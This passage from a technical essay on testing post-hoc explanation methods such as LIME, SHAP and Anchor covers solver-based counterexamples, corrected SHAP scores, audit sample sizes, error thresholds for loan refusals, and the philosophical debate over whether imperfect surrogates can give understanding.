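| Lending (loans that turn out bad) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Compas (defendants) | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

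Both methods did best on the lending data, where few features were needed to settle a decision. After the solver corrected or trimmed Anchor's explanations, they averaged 1.4 features for lending and 9.0 for German credit. Anchor's original explanations for German credit averaged only 2.2 features, which helps explain why nearly all of them had counterexamples.

The user has to set how many features LIME shows, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of an abductive explanation that the solver had already found for the same case. That was enough features for a sufficient set but left little room for a wrong choice. With longer lists, fewer of LIME's explanations would have been optimistic (not sufficient for the decision), though more might have been pessimistic (sufficient, but with features that could be dropped). Some were pessimistic even at this length. This is possible because no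 feature can be dropped from an abductive explanation, but it isn't always the smallest sufficient set. For German credit, the smallest sets averaged 6.3 features.

LIME is meant to describe the model near one case, but the solver searches all possible inputs, so a counterexample may look nothing like the applicant. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that local methods could be expected to fail a global check. The percentages measure how often a reader would be wrong to treat LIME's features as a guarantee of the decision, not how often LIME misdescribes the model near the explained case. The R² tests are a better measure of that.

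### Ruling out impossible inputs

Some counterexamples describe people who could not exist. For the census data, for example, the solver can consider a husband who has never married. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, first searched each dataset for rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if someone is a husband, that person is married". They then restricted the solver to inputs that satisfied all of these rules.

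The researchers tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, with three kinds of model: decision lists (a series of if-then-else rules), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks, whose weights can take only two values. LIME and SHAP can give every feature a weight, so they counted a feature as named if the sign of its weight supported the decision, whatever the weight's size. The table gives the average share of explanations that were correct.

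| Method | Model | All inputs allowed | Impossible inputs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Decision lists | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| LIME | Boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| LIME | Binarized networks | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | Decision lists | 49.5% | 91.7% |
| SHAP | Boosted trees | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| SHAP | Binarized networks | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchor | Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Anchor | Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
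| Anchor | Binarized networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Much of the apparent failure in the middle column came from inputs that the rules exclude. The rules also make shorter explanations sufficient. If an explanation already includes the fact that someone is a husband, adding that he is married does nothing more to guarantee the model's decision. For decision lists on the census data, the average size of the smallest sufficient sets fell from 7.5 features to 3.7.

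SHAP's high scores are less impressive than they look, because this test doesn't penalise long explanations. Yu and colleagues found that the vast majority of correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features, often many. The test also counted a feature as named even if its supporting SHAP value was tiny, whereas readers usually see only the few features with the largest values. Ignatiev and colleagues fixed the length of LIME's explanations, so LIME's results in the two studies aren't comparable.

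The rules may also exclude real people, because a combination that never appears in the training data could be rare rather than impossible. On average, each rule held for about 99% of the cases kept back from training, but the method found around 2,000 rules per dataset, so a new applicant could easily break at least one. When the solver excludes inputs like that applicant's, it may accept an explanation that has a real counterexample. The true share of correct explanations therefore probably lies between the two columns.

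### When SHAP gives zero to a feature that matters

The same logic led to a dispute about SHAP. A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compared relevance with exact SHAP values for the 65,534 possible yes-or-no models that have four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. The SHAP background was all 16 possible inputs, weighted equally.

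| What SHAP did | Models with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an irrelevant feature a nonzero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| Ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| Gave a relevant feature zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| Ranked an irrelevant feature above all others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The paper emphasises the percentages of models, which are higher than the percentages of cases because a model counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. The study gives every possible model equal weight, and most of these look more like random tables of answers than models a bank would train.

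The loan model shows how the most common disagreement arises. The refused applicant has high income and high debt, and the background is all four possible applicants. The model approves a quarter of them overall, half of those with high income, and none of those with high debt. SHAP gives income +⅛ and debt −⅜, and ¼ + ⅛ − ⅜ = 0, which is the model's output for a refusal. Income is irrelevant by the logical definition, because high debt guarantees a refusal at any income. But SHAP's +⅛ is not a mistake if we read it as "high income usually helps with this lender".

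A zero for a relevant feature is harder to defend. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, gave a small example, a model that predicts a number from two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1,1), feature 1 determines the output, because feature 2 makes no difference as long as feature 1 is 1. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a value of zero and feature 2 a value of ¼. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output from ¾ to 1, but fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1¼ to 1, so the two changes cancel. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a general version in which feature 2's value can be arbitrarily large while feature 1's stays at zero.

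*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends these examples to models with a limit on how fast the output can change, so the examples don't depend on outputs that jump.

The disagreement is about what "no influence" means. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to predictions before SHAP existed. In a 2010 paper that Marques-Silva and Huang quote, they promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. The mathematics guarantees this only for a feature that never changes the average prediction, whichever other features are known. Feature 2 has no influence once we know feature 1, but it has a large influence while feature 1 is unknown, and SHAP counts both situations.

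SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average, while an abductive explanation shows what would guarantee the prediction. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of explanation. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) goes further and discourages using the usual SHAP definition at all, because nobody can tell in advance when it will mislead. The elimination rule would treat a feature with a SHAP value of zero as safe to ignore, and this objection is a strong reason not to. The objection is weaker for someone who only wants to know how a case differs from the average.

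Computing SHAP values more accurately won't resolve this problem, because the examples above already use exact values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates provable bounds on the exact SHAP values of neural networks, which helps testers measure estimation errors.

### Corrected SHAP scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. A year later, the same two researchers and Létoffé placed the fault elsewhere. A Shapley value divides whatever the function v says a group of features is worth, and SHAP sets v to the average output when those features are known. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the Shapley formula but changes the game:

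v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise

Political scientists have long measured voting power the same way, giving a group of voters 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it can't. A feature's corrected score is the share of orderings in which adding it settles the decision. In the two-feature example, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the refused loan applicant, debt gets 1 and income gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

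The new scores also stay the same if someone renumbers the classes, whereas ordinary SHAP scores change because they average the class numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only relevant feature and −0.5 to an irrelevant one.

Corrected scores still lose information. For applicant (1,1), each feature gets ½ at both lenders, but both features are necessary at the first and either is enough at the second. The abductive explanations do distinguish the two lenders. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the decision.

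The corrected scores can also be slow to compute. For some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to calculate, they are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, so the 2024 paper also tried a faster substitute. It replaced the model's output with 1 if the decision matched the original and 0 if it didn't, then ran the ordinary SHAP software. Across 112 cases from six small trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the substitute never did. But the trees came from an earlier paper about SHAP's failures. The substitute still explains a yes-or-no model by averages, and the count over four-feature models shows that such explanations can go wrong.

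*The Explanation Game* introduced nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For models too complex for a solver, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a feature can look decisive by accident. For example, if nobody else in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample.

The 2026 paper compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, which is more varied than the paper's conclusion of "essentially no correlation" suggests. Iris has only four features, so even random rankings would overlap a good deal. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also found cases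 with almost no overlap and others above 0.9. Low overlap confirms that the two games often rank features differently, but it can't show which ranking a user should want. Other games are possible, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on databases, proposes more Shapley-based scores as possible replacements for SHAP's.

### Deletion and sufficiency scores

When testers don't have the model's formula, they usually replace features and measure how the output changes. A *deletion score* measures how much the output drops when the tester replaces the features the explanation ranks highest. A *sufficiency score* measures how much it drops when the tester keeps those features and replaces the rest. A good explanation should have a high deletion score and a low sufficiency score.

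The deletion and sufficiency scores can disagree completely. Suppose an explanation of applicant (1,1)'s approval names only income, and the tester takes replacement values from (0,0). At the first lender, income is necessary but not sufficient. Replacing it changes the output from 1 to 0, which is a perfect deletion score, but keeping only income also gives 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency score. At the second lender, income is sufficient but not necessary, so the output stays at 1 in both tests. The deletion score is then the worst possible and the sufficiency score is perfect.

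The sufficiency score is the closer of the two to the elimination rule, but it replaces all the unnamed features at once and tries only one replacement. The elimination rule requires testing every combination of unnamed features, and the solver also tests every value they can take. An explanation can therefore have a good sufficiency score despite a counterexample that either of the stricter tests would find.

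Both scores can also penalise an explanation for the model's reaction to strange inputs. A photograph with grey patches, or a review with half its words missing, may look like nothing in the training data. If the output drops, the tester can't tell whether the model lost information it needed or responded oddly to the damage. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced this problem by training their bird classifier on incomplete birds, but someone auditing a bank's finished model can't usually retrain it. The choice of what replaces the removed features can even determine which method scores better, as it did when Han and colleagues switched from zeros to random noise.

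Yu and colleagues' rules could help here too, by excluding replacements that produce people who couldn't exist, but they wouldn't help with photographs, because nobody can list the rules that make a picture realistic.

### Why map and elimination can come apart

The map rule checks only the surrogate's outputs, and the elimination rule checks only its list of irrelevant features, so an explanation can satisfy either rule while breaking the other.

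The two-feature example satisfies map at the explained point, where SHAP's base value and shares add up to the model's output, ¾ + 0 + ¼ = 1. But SHAP gives feature 1 a share of 0, marking it as irrelevant, even though changing that feature from 1 to 0 raises the output to 1½. The match at the explained point doesn't reveal this problem, because local accuracy constrains only the total.

The opposite can happen with the refused applicant who has high income and high debt. Suppose a surrogate uses only debt, refusing everyone with high debt and approving everyone else. It passes elimination for this applicant, since no change to income would reverse the refusal. But it breaks map because it approves the applicant with low income and low debt, whom the black box refuses.

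The conflict would disappear if a single surrogate matched the black box on every possible input, since both would then depend on the same features. LIME and SHAP rarely come close to this. Their surrogates are local, testers check them on a limited set of inputs, and readers often treat low-ranked features as irrelevant even when their weights aren't zero. For any of these reasons, a feature can matter to the decision but hardly affect the measured agreement. As Sullivan points out, people can also exploit this to produce explanations that hide a decisive feature while overall agreement stays high.

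## Accepting agreement that holds with high probability

The map and elimination rules allow no exceptions, but Sullivan's prob rule requires only that the chosen rule hold with a probability above t. Before anyone can measure prob(map), they have to settle four questions:

- *Which inputs?* The tester needs a distribution of inputs, with a frequency for each kind.
- *What is a match?* The two models could have to give the same label, or scores within a stated distance of each other.
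- *How high is t?*
- *What does t apply to?* It could be the share of inputs on which one explanation matches the black box, or the share of explanations that are good enough.

The mix of inputs and the definition of a match can each reverse a result, even if the model and the surrogate stay the same. SHAP's surrogate for loan applicant (1,1), with (0,0) as the reference, gives the model's label for those two applicants and the wrong label for the other two. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, agreement is 50%. But people with high incomes may tend to have low debt. If 45% of applicants are (1,1), 45% are (0,0) and each other kind makes up 5%, agreement is 90%. The equal-weight LIME-style surrogate misses every score by exactly 0.25, so it agrees with the model on all applicants if the tester accepts gaps of up to 0.25, and on none if the limit is 0.2.

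### One threshold within explanations and another across them

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the two levels separately. Their error for a single explanation, the share of inputs in its region on which the surrogate and the black box disagree, is called the *local loss*. The tester then chooses a limit γ for the local loss. The *explainability loss* is the share of explanations that reach the limit:

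explainability loss = P( local loss(x) ≥ γ )

The explained cases and the inputs in their regions both come from the real population, such as a bank's applicants.

Averaging the local losses would be simpler, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Suppose two banks each explain 1,000 decisions:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
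|---|---|---|
| Local losses | 5% for all 1,000 explanations | 50% for 100 explanations, 0% for 900 |
| Average local loss | 5% | 5% |
| Explainability loss, γ = 0.2 | 0% | 10% |
| Explainability loss, γ = 0.04 | 100% | 10% |

A surrogate with a local loss of 50% predicts the model's decisions no better than a coin flip, so 100 of Bank B's customers have a worthless explanation. The average does not show this. The last row shows that which bank looks worse can also depend on γ, so testers should choose γ before they see the results.

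Sullivan's formula for prob(map) begins "for every x". If we read it literally and set γ to 1 − t, it requires an explainability loss of zero. With t = 0.8, Bank A meets this requirement and Bank B doesn't. If we drop "for every x" and apply t to the average instead, both banks pass with an average of 95%.

The average local loss limits how many explanations can be bad. If the average is a, at most a share a/γ of the explanations can have a loss of γ or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above a. This limit is often too high to be useful. With an average agreement of 85% (a = 0.15) and γ = 0.2, up to 75% of the explanations could be unacceptable.

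### Why outsiders can't check small regions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked whether people who don't trust a company could check its explanations. In their setting, the checkers might be a group of applicants who pool their records, or a charity that does so for them. The checkers see the model's decision and the explanation for each of n cases, but they can't run the model on inputs of their own.

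To check one explanation, applicants who pool their records need data from others who fall inside its region. If the region contains a share λ of the population, they can expect about nλ of their n records to fall inside it. With 10,000 records and a region that covers one applicant in a thousand, that is about ten records, too few for a good estimate of the local loss.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the group can't always get around this by combining rough estimates from many regions. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, every auditing procedure gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time for some classifier and set of explanations. The proof constructs classifiers that look identical to anyone who sees only a few cases per region, although their explainability losses differ. The explanations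 it uses are about as simple as possible, each assigning a single label to a box-shaped region.

They also give a procedure that works if there are enough cases. It splits the records in half and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. If we leave out constants and logarithms, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

cases. Here ε₂ is the error that the auditor accepts in the final percentage, and ε₁ is how much they let γ blur. With γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.1, for example, an explanation with a local loss between 0.18 and 0.22 may count as either good or bad. If ε₂ is 0.02 and the smallest region covers one applicant in a hundred, the formula gives about 250,000 cases. If it covers one in ten thousand, the formula gives 25 million.

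With many features, regions can be far smaller than that. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose someone explains a point on the outer sphere with a linear classifier inside a ball. If the ball is large, it includes curved pieces of more than one sphere that no flat boundary can separate, and the local loss is at least 1/6. If the ball is small enough to avoid this, it contains at most a share 3^(1−d) of the data in d dimensions, which is less than a billionth when d is 20.

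They designed this example to be hard and set the gaps between the spheres according to the number of dimensions, so it doesn't prove that ordinary models behave this way. Their argument about photographs is informal. An explanation that highlights parts of one picture would hardly predict the model's output for any other natural picture, which suggests that the region where the explanation applies contains almost no real data.

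They conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that explanations of complex models are honest, and that doing so would take an auditor with more access. Such an auditor could generate inputs inside a region and run the model on them instead of waiting for applicants, but access to the model doesn't provide a realistic population. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how many cases it takes to estimate the average label in the region around each point. For explanations that assign one label to a whole region, this average gives the local loss directly. They prove that the task can be hard, or impossible with any fixed number of cases, even for someone who already knows the classifier's label for every input, because the average also depends on how common each kind of person in the region is, which can only be learned from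 data. Many small, separate regions make the task harder, because each case then provides information about only one of them.

### How many cases a test needs

For someone who can draw independent test cases from the right distribution, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true agreement rate:

P( |measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, so n = ln(40)/(2ε²). Estimating agreement to within two percentage points (ε = 0.02) takes about 4,600 cases, within one point about 18,400, and within five about 740. If a tester reports 85% agreement from 100 cases, the margin is almost 14 points. The inequality then can't rule out a true rate anywhere from 72% to 98%, so the result doesn't establish that agreement exceeds 80%.

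The cases have to be independent. A tester who makes 100 altered copies of each of 46 applicants has 4,600 comparisons but only 46 applicants. Those comparisons may be enough to measure agreement around those 46 people, but they are weak evidence of how well the explanations would match the model for other applicants.

Testing many explanations at once requires more cases for each. If a bank wants 95% confidence that its estimates of the local losses of 1,000 explanations are all within two points of their true values, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. Each explanation then gets 0.005%, and the number of cases it needs rises from 4,600 to about 13,200. The full test takes about 13 million runs of the model, which requires little compute for a small loan model but a lot for a large language model.

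An explanation that matches the model in every test may still disagree with it on other inputs. If the true agreement rate is p, the chance of 1,000 matches in a row is p¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.997, so 1,000 matches without a failure support an agreement rate of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. Ten thousand matches without a failure raise that bound to about 99.97%.

Sampling can't establish the map rule itself. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible inputs. If a surrogate is wrong about just one of them, a random sample of 4,600 inputs has about a 1 in 230,000 chance of including it. To establish the rule, a tester has to check every input or prove the match from the model's formula, as a solver can.

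### Anchors and the 95% rule

Before Sullivan proposed Prob(elimination), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published a closely related method called Anchor. Their *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presented an early version in the same year as LIME, and their *Anchors* (2018) developed it into the version that others have tested. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the explained case meets and that nearly always lead to the same decision. One anchor for a model of bad loans was a credit score of 649 or lower. In a review containing the sentence "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together were an anchor for a positive rating.

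The *precision* of an anchor A is the share of altered inputs z that get the original decision, when every z meets A's conditions:

precision(A) = P( b(z) = b(x), given that z meets A )

Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least τ = 0.95. This requirement is prob(elimination) with a stated distribution and one simplification. Anchor replaces all the unnamed features together, whereas the elimination rule covers every combination of them. For tables, Anchor fixes the named conditions and takes the other values from a single real record, which avoids some of the impossible records that replacing each feature separately would create.

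Anchor estimates precision by sampling, so it requires a confidence level of 1 − δ that the precision is at least τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Up to 5% of the inputs that meet the conditions can therefore get another decision, and there is up to a 5% chance that the true share is higher.

The search works as follows.

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
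2. Make longer rules by adding one of the explained case's feature values as a condition.
3. Run the black box on inputs that meet each new rule, concentrating on the rules that are hardest to tell apart, and keep the ten that seem most precise.
4. Repeat, and return the rule with the widest *coverage* among those that reach the target.

Coverage is the share of all inputs to which a rule applies. It matters because a rule that lists every feature of the case always has perfect precision but, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted in the early version, is useless. An explanation can pass the elimination rule in the same way, by naming everything.

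Ribeiro and colleagues tested the anchors on new people from three datasets, with three types of model for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and was slightly below the target for two of the nine models. When they applied LIME's linear surrogates to everyone in the test data, only 65.7% to 81.0% of the predictions were right. This is a harsh test for a local method, but LIME's explanations don't show where they stop applying. Anchors do show this, but their average coverage was only 1.1% to 28.6% of people. When the researchers also limited which people LIME's surrogates were applied to, using cut-offs tuned on the test data to equal the anchors' precision, LIME covered more people than the anchors for five of the nine models.

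They also asked 26 students to predict a model's decisions and let them answer "I don't know". After one explanation of a census model, students shown an anchor made a prediction 43% of the time and were always right when they did. Students shown a LIME explanation made a prediction 89% of the time and were right in 68% of those cases. The gap in accuracy was not consistent. After a second explanation, 87% of predictions were right with anchors and 90% with LIME. For a model of reoffending, both groups were right about 98% of the time after one explanation, but the LIME group fell to 73% after two.

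Ignatiev and colleagues found that a solver could refute 80.5% of Anchor's explanations for the census data, which is compatible with a precision of 95%. One counterexample is enough to refute an explanation, and a rule with 5% exceptions has many. The counterexample can also be an input that Anchor would never draw from the data.

Decisions near the boundary are difficult for any method of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues show a census case in which the model gave a 0.57 probability of a high salary. The anchor had to include nine of the person's twelve features, so it applied to hardly anyone else. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative here, as long as readers don't apply it to other people.

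### Linear explanations with a bounded error

An anchor names features but doesn't show how much each contributed or in which direction. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) combine a list of weights, like LIME's, with a guarantee like Anchor's. In their example, a customer gets an interest rate of 8%. A low debt-to-income ratio lowers the rate by 3 points, and a short credit history raises it by 11.

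Each input is a list of conditions, coded +1 if true and −1 if false. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of which are nonzero. The weighted sum w·x must equal the model's output b(x) exactly, which is SHAP's local accuracy condition applied to a short explanation. Two errors are both based on a quarter of the squared difference between two outputs. For decisions coded +1 and −1, this quantity is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

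- *Relevance error* compares the model's output for x with its outputs for inputs that have the same weighted sum as x. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that get a different decision.
- *Fidelity error* compares the surrogate's output with the model's on all inputs around x.

Relevance error corresponds to prob(elimination). A relevance error of 0.05 means that the decision holds for 95% of the inputs that are equivalent to x under the explanation. These include every input with the same values as x on the named features, and can also include inputs where two named features have changed but their effects cancel.

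Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard for neural networks, because a program has to search for the best features and also count how often the decision changes for each choice. Fidelity error is much easier to estimate by sampling, so Koriche and colleagues minimise that and prove that relevance error can't be much larger:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

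The number σ controls how close the inputs are to x. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others. On average, half of the features change when σ = 0, and about 27% change when σ = 1.

The proof starts with the inputs that have the same weighted sum as x. The surrogate outputs b(x) on all of them, so its error on each is the gap between the model's output there and its output for x. The average error over these inputs is therefore the relevance error. These inputs include every input that keeps x's values on the k named features, so they make up at least a share 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k of all inputs. The fidelity error averages over all inputs, so it is at least that share of the relevance error. Rearranging gives the bound.

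In the loan model, the relevance error can equal the bound. Suppose an explanation of (1,1)'s approval includes only income, with a weight of 1, and σ is 0. The surrogate approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else, so it is wrong about one applicant in four, and the fidelity error is ¼. The model refuses one of the two applicants with high incomes, so the relevance error is ½. The bound is (1 + 1)¹ × ¼, which is also ½.

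The bound works in only one direction. In the same coding, SHAP's explanation gives income and debt a weight of ½ each. No other applicant has the same sum as (1,1), so the relevance error is zero. But the surrogate scores two of the four applicants wrongly, and its fidelity error is ⅛.

For k = 5, the multiplier is about 4.8 when σ is 1, 1.9 when σ is 2, and 1.3 when σ is 3. So when σ is 2, a fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a relevance error below 0.04.

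### Why LIME misses the prediction it explains

Koriche and colleagues compared their method with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, explaining ten predictions from each. They allowed five terms per explanation, used 5,000 samples and set σ to 1. LIME's surrogate did not match the prediction it was explaining in any of the 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the error was larger than 1, enough to move the score past the midpoint between the two decisions.

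LIME does not guarantee local accuracy, and a surrogate with only five terms can rarely have the best average fit and also match the model exactly at one chosen point. The further LIME was from the model's output at that point, the further its fidelity error tended to fall below that of the best explanation with an exact match (correlation 0.92).

The table compares LIME with an exact solver that finds the best explanation under Koriche and colleagues' conditions. Lower numbers are better.

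| Dataset | Fidelity error, solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Compas (defendants) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Speed dating | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.257 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

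LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. With ten cases per dataset, the individual differences are uncertain. On Compas, for example, the standard deviations are larger than the averages. The consistency across datasets is better evidence. More samples didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, their methods did better with 100 than LIME did with 100,000.

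The set-up favours their method, which they designed to meet the conditions they then tested. They also gave LIME the networks' yes-or-no decisions in the classification tasks, although people normally use LIME on probabilities, which change more smoothly and are easier to fit with a linear model. This choice can't explain the misses in the 80 regression cases, where the outputs were continuous.

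The guaranteed limit on relevance error is also much higher than the measured error. For the census data, the solver's fidelity error of 0.152 multiplied by 4.8 guarantees only a relevance error below 0.73, but the measured value was 0.094. Measuring relevance error directly is therefore a better way to check whether the named features nearly determine a decision. The sampling can also produce impossible cases. Koriche and colleagues split numbers such as age into bands, with one switch per band, and changed every switch independently, so a sample could put one person in two age bands at once.

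Their experiments give no result for SHAP. Kernel SHAP usually gives every feature a value, which exceeds the five-term limit, and keeping only the five largest values violates local accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold for debugging and for refusals

A developer looking for a fault in a model can accept a fairly low t, because they can read many explanations and look for a pattern. Suppose each explanation has an 80% chance of identifying the right feature. If the developer reads 11 explanations of similar errors, most of them will identify the right feature about 99% of the time. A wrong lead wastes some time, but the developer can test it by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

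This calculation requires the explanations' errors to be independent. If LIME misses the same interaction in every case, all 11 explanations can be wrong in the same way, and reading more of them won't help.

A refused applicant has one explanation and usually no access to the model. If a bank refuses 10,000 people and 80% of its explanations are good enough, 2,000 people get a bad one. At 95% the number is 500, and at 99.7% it is 30. An applicant could easily share Sullivan's doubt about whether 0.8 is enough. One group may also get most of the bad explanations. If half of the explanations are bad for a group that makes up 4% of applicants, and all others are good, the explainability loss is only 2%. A bank should therefore report the loss separately for different groups.

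Raising the threshold within each explanation usually means including more features. Koriche and colleagues illustrate this with an invented loan applicant. Six conditions guarantee the approval, but 98% of applicants who meet just the two conditions on income and debt-to-income ratio are also approved. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting pieces of information at once. For most applicants, two reasons with a stated exception rate of 2% are probably more useful than six reasons with no exceptions. Applicants still need to know about the exceptions, because the two reasons nearly always lead to approval but don't guarantee it.

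American lenders have a legal reason to care about individual explanations. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders must give refused applicants accurate, specific reasons, including the principal ones, however complex the model is. Lenders that use after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations. A high average agreement rate would probably not satisfy an applicant who was given the wrong reason.

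A lender can run its own model, so it can test the explanation each applicant will read instead of relying on an average. Before it sends a letter, it can fix the features named in the explanation, draw about 4,600 realistic sets of values for the others, and count how often the refusal stands. If it stands in at least 97% of them, Hoeffding's inequality supports a true rate of at least 95% for that applicant. If the share is lower, the lender can add a feature to the explanation or ask an employee to review the case. The test would take little computation for a typical credit model.

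## Whether an imperfect match counts against LIME and SHAP

A lender that tests each explanation before sending it can keep errors rare but can't eliminate them. Cynthia Rudin considers such errors a reason to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions. Several philosophers disagree, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are wrong in places.

### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

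Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if an explanation matched a black box completely, people could make decisions with the explanation and discard the black box. So if the black box is worth keeping, a simpler explanation of it must be wrong somewhere.

This argument is convincing for an explanation that covers a whole model, but it doesn't show where the errors are. A LIME surrogate could match a bank's model for everyone similar to the applicant and be wrong only for people very different from them. That surrogate couldn't replace the model, but it might still be right about everything the applicant wants to know.

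Rudin also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Users don't know which tenth, so Rudin concludes that they can't trust any of the explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either. But the share of matching predictions isn't the share of correct explanations. A lender can run both models on an application and withhold the explanation if the labels differ. This check can't catch an explanation that matches the black box's label for the wrong reason, so the true share of bad explanations could be well above or below 10%. Untrustworthy explanations also don't make the black box untrustworthy, because a lender can measure its accuracy without any explanation.

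### Fleisher's comparison with scientific models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls this kind of criticism the *rationalization objection*. The objection is that the explanation is a plausible story made up after the fact. Fleisher reconstructs it as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. The surrogate doesn't match the black box perfectly.
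3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same faults. Biologists use one such model to explain why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to others that failed to find a meal. The model is a repeated game in which players do better in the long run if they return favours. It assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, both of which are false of bats. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and genetics, which makes the long-run benefit of sharing easier to see.

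Fleisher argues that LIME has the same advantages as such models. Its surrogate is simple enough to follow. It gives unimportant features a weight of zero, so the reader knows to ignore them. It also focuses on small changes to the input, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

The comparison is weakest where LIME gives a feature a weight of zero. Physicists can use the longer gas equation to check that the forces between particles hardly matter in a thin gas. LIME includes no such check, and Garreau and von Luxburg showed that it can give a weight of zero to a feature with a large effect. LIME's usual method for tables also draws its copies from the whole population, so it may not focus on small changes.

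Sullivan replies that a method can aim at minimalist idealization without achieving it. The two positions are compatible, because Fleisher argues only that nothing in principle rules out understanding. Fleisher wants people to judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, by their fit with the evidence and their predictive power. Fleisher also admits that successful uses may currently be rare.

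Fleisher also holds that a bank fails to respect an applicant's right to an explanation if it says low income led to a refusal when the decision was really based on something else. Even on Fleisher's defence of LIME, then, an approximate reason isn't good enough if it names the wrong feature.

### A stated range of validity

The ideal gas law would fail the map rule, but physicists keep it because they know roughly when it works. If only the first correction in the longer equation matters, that equation becomes PV/NkT = 1 + B/V, and the ideal gas law is off by less than 1% whenever the volume V is more than 100 times the size of B. This region, together with the limit on the error inside it, is a *range of validity*.

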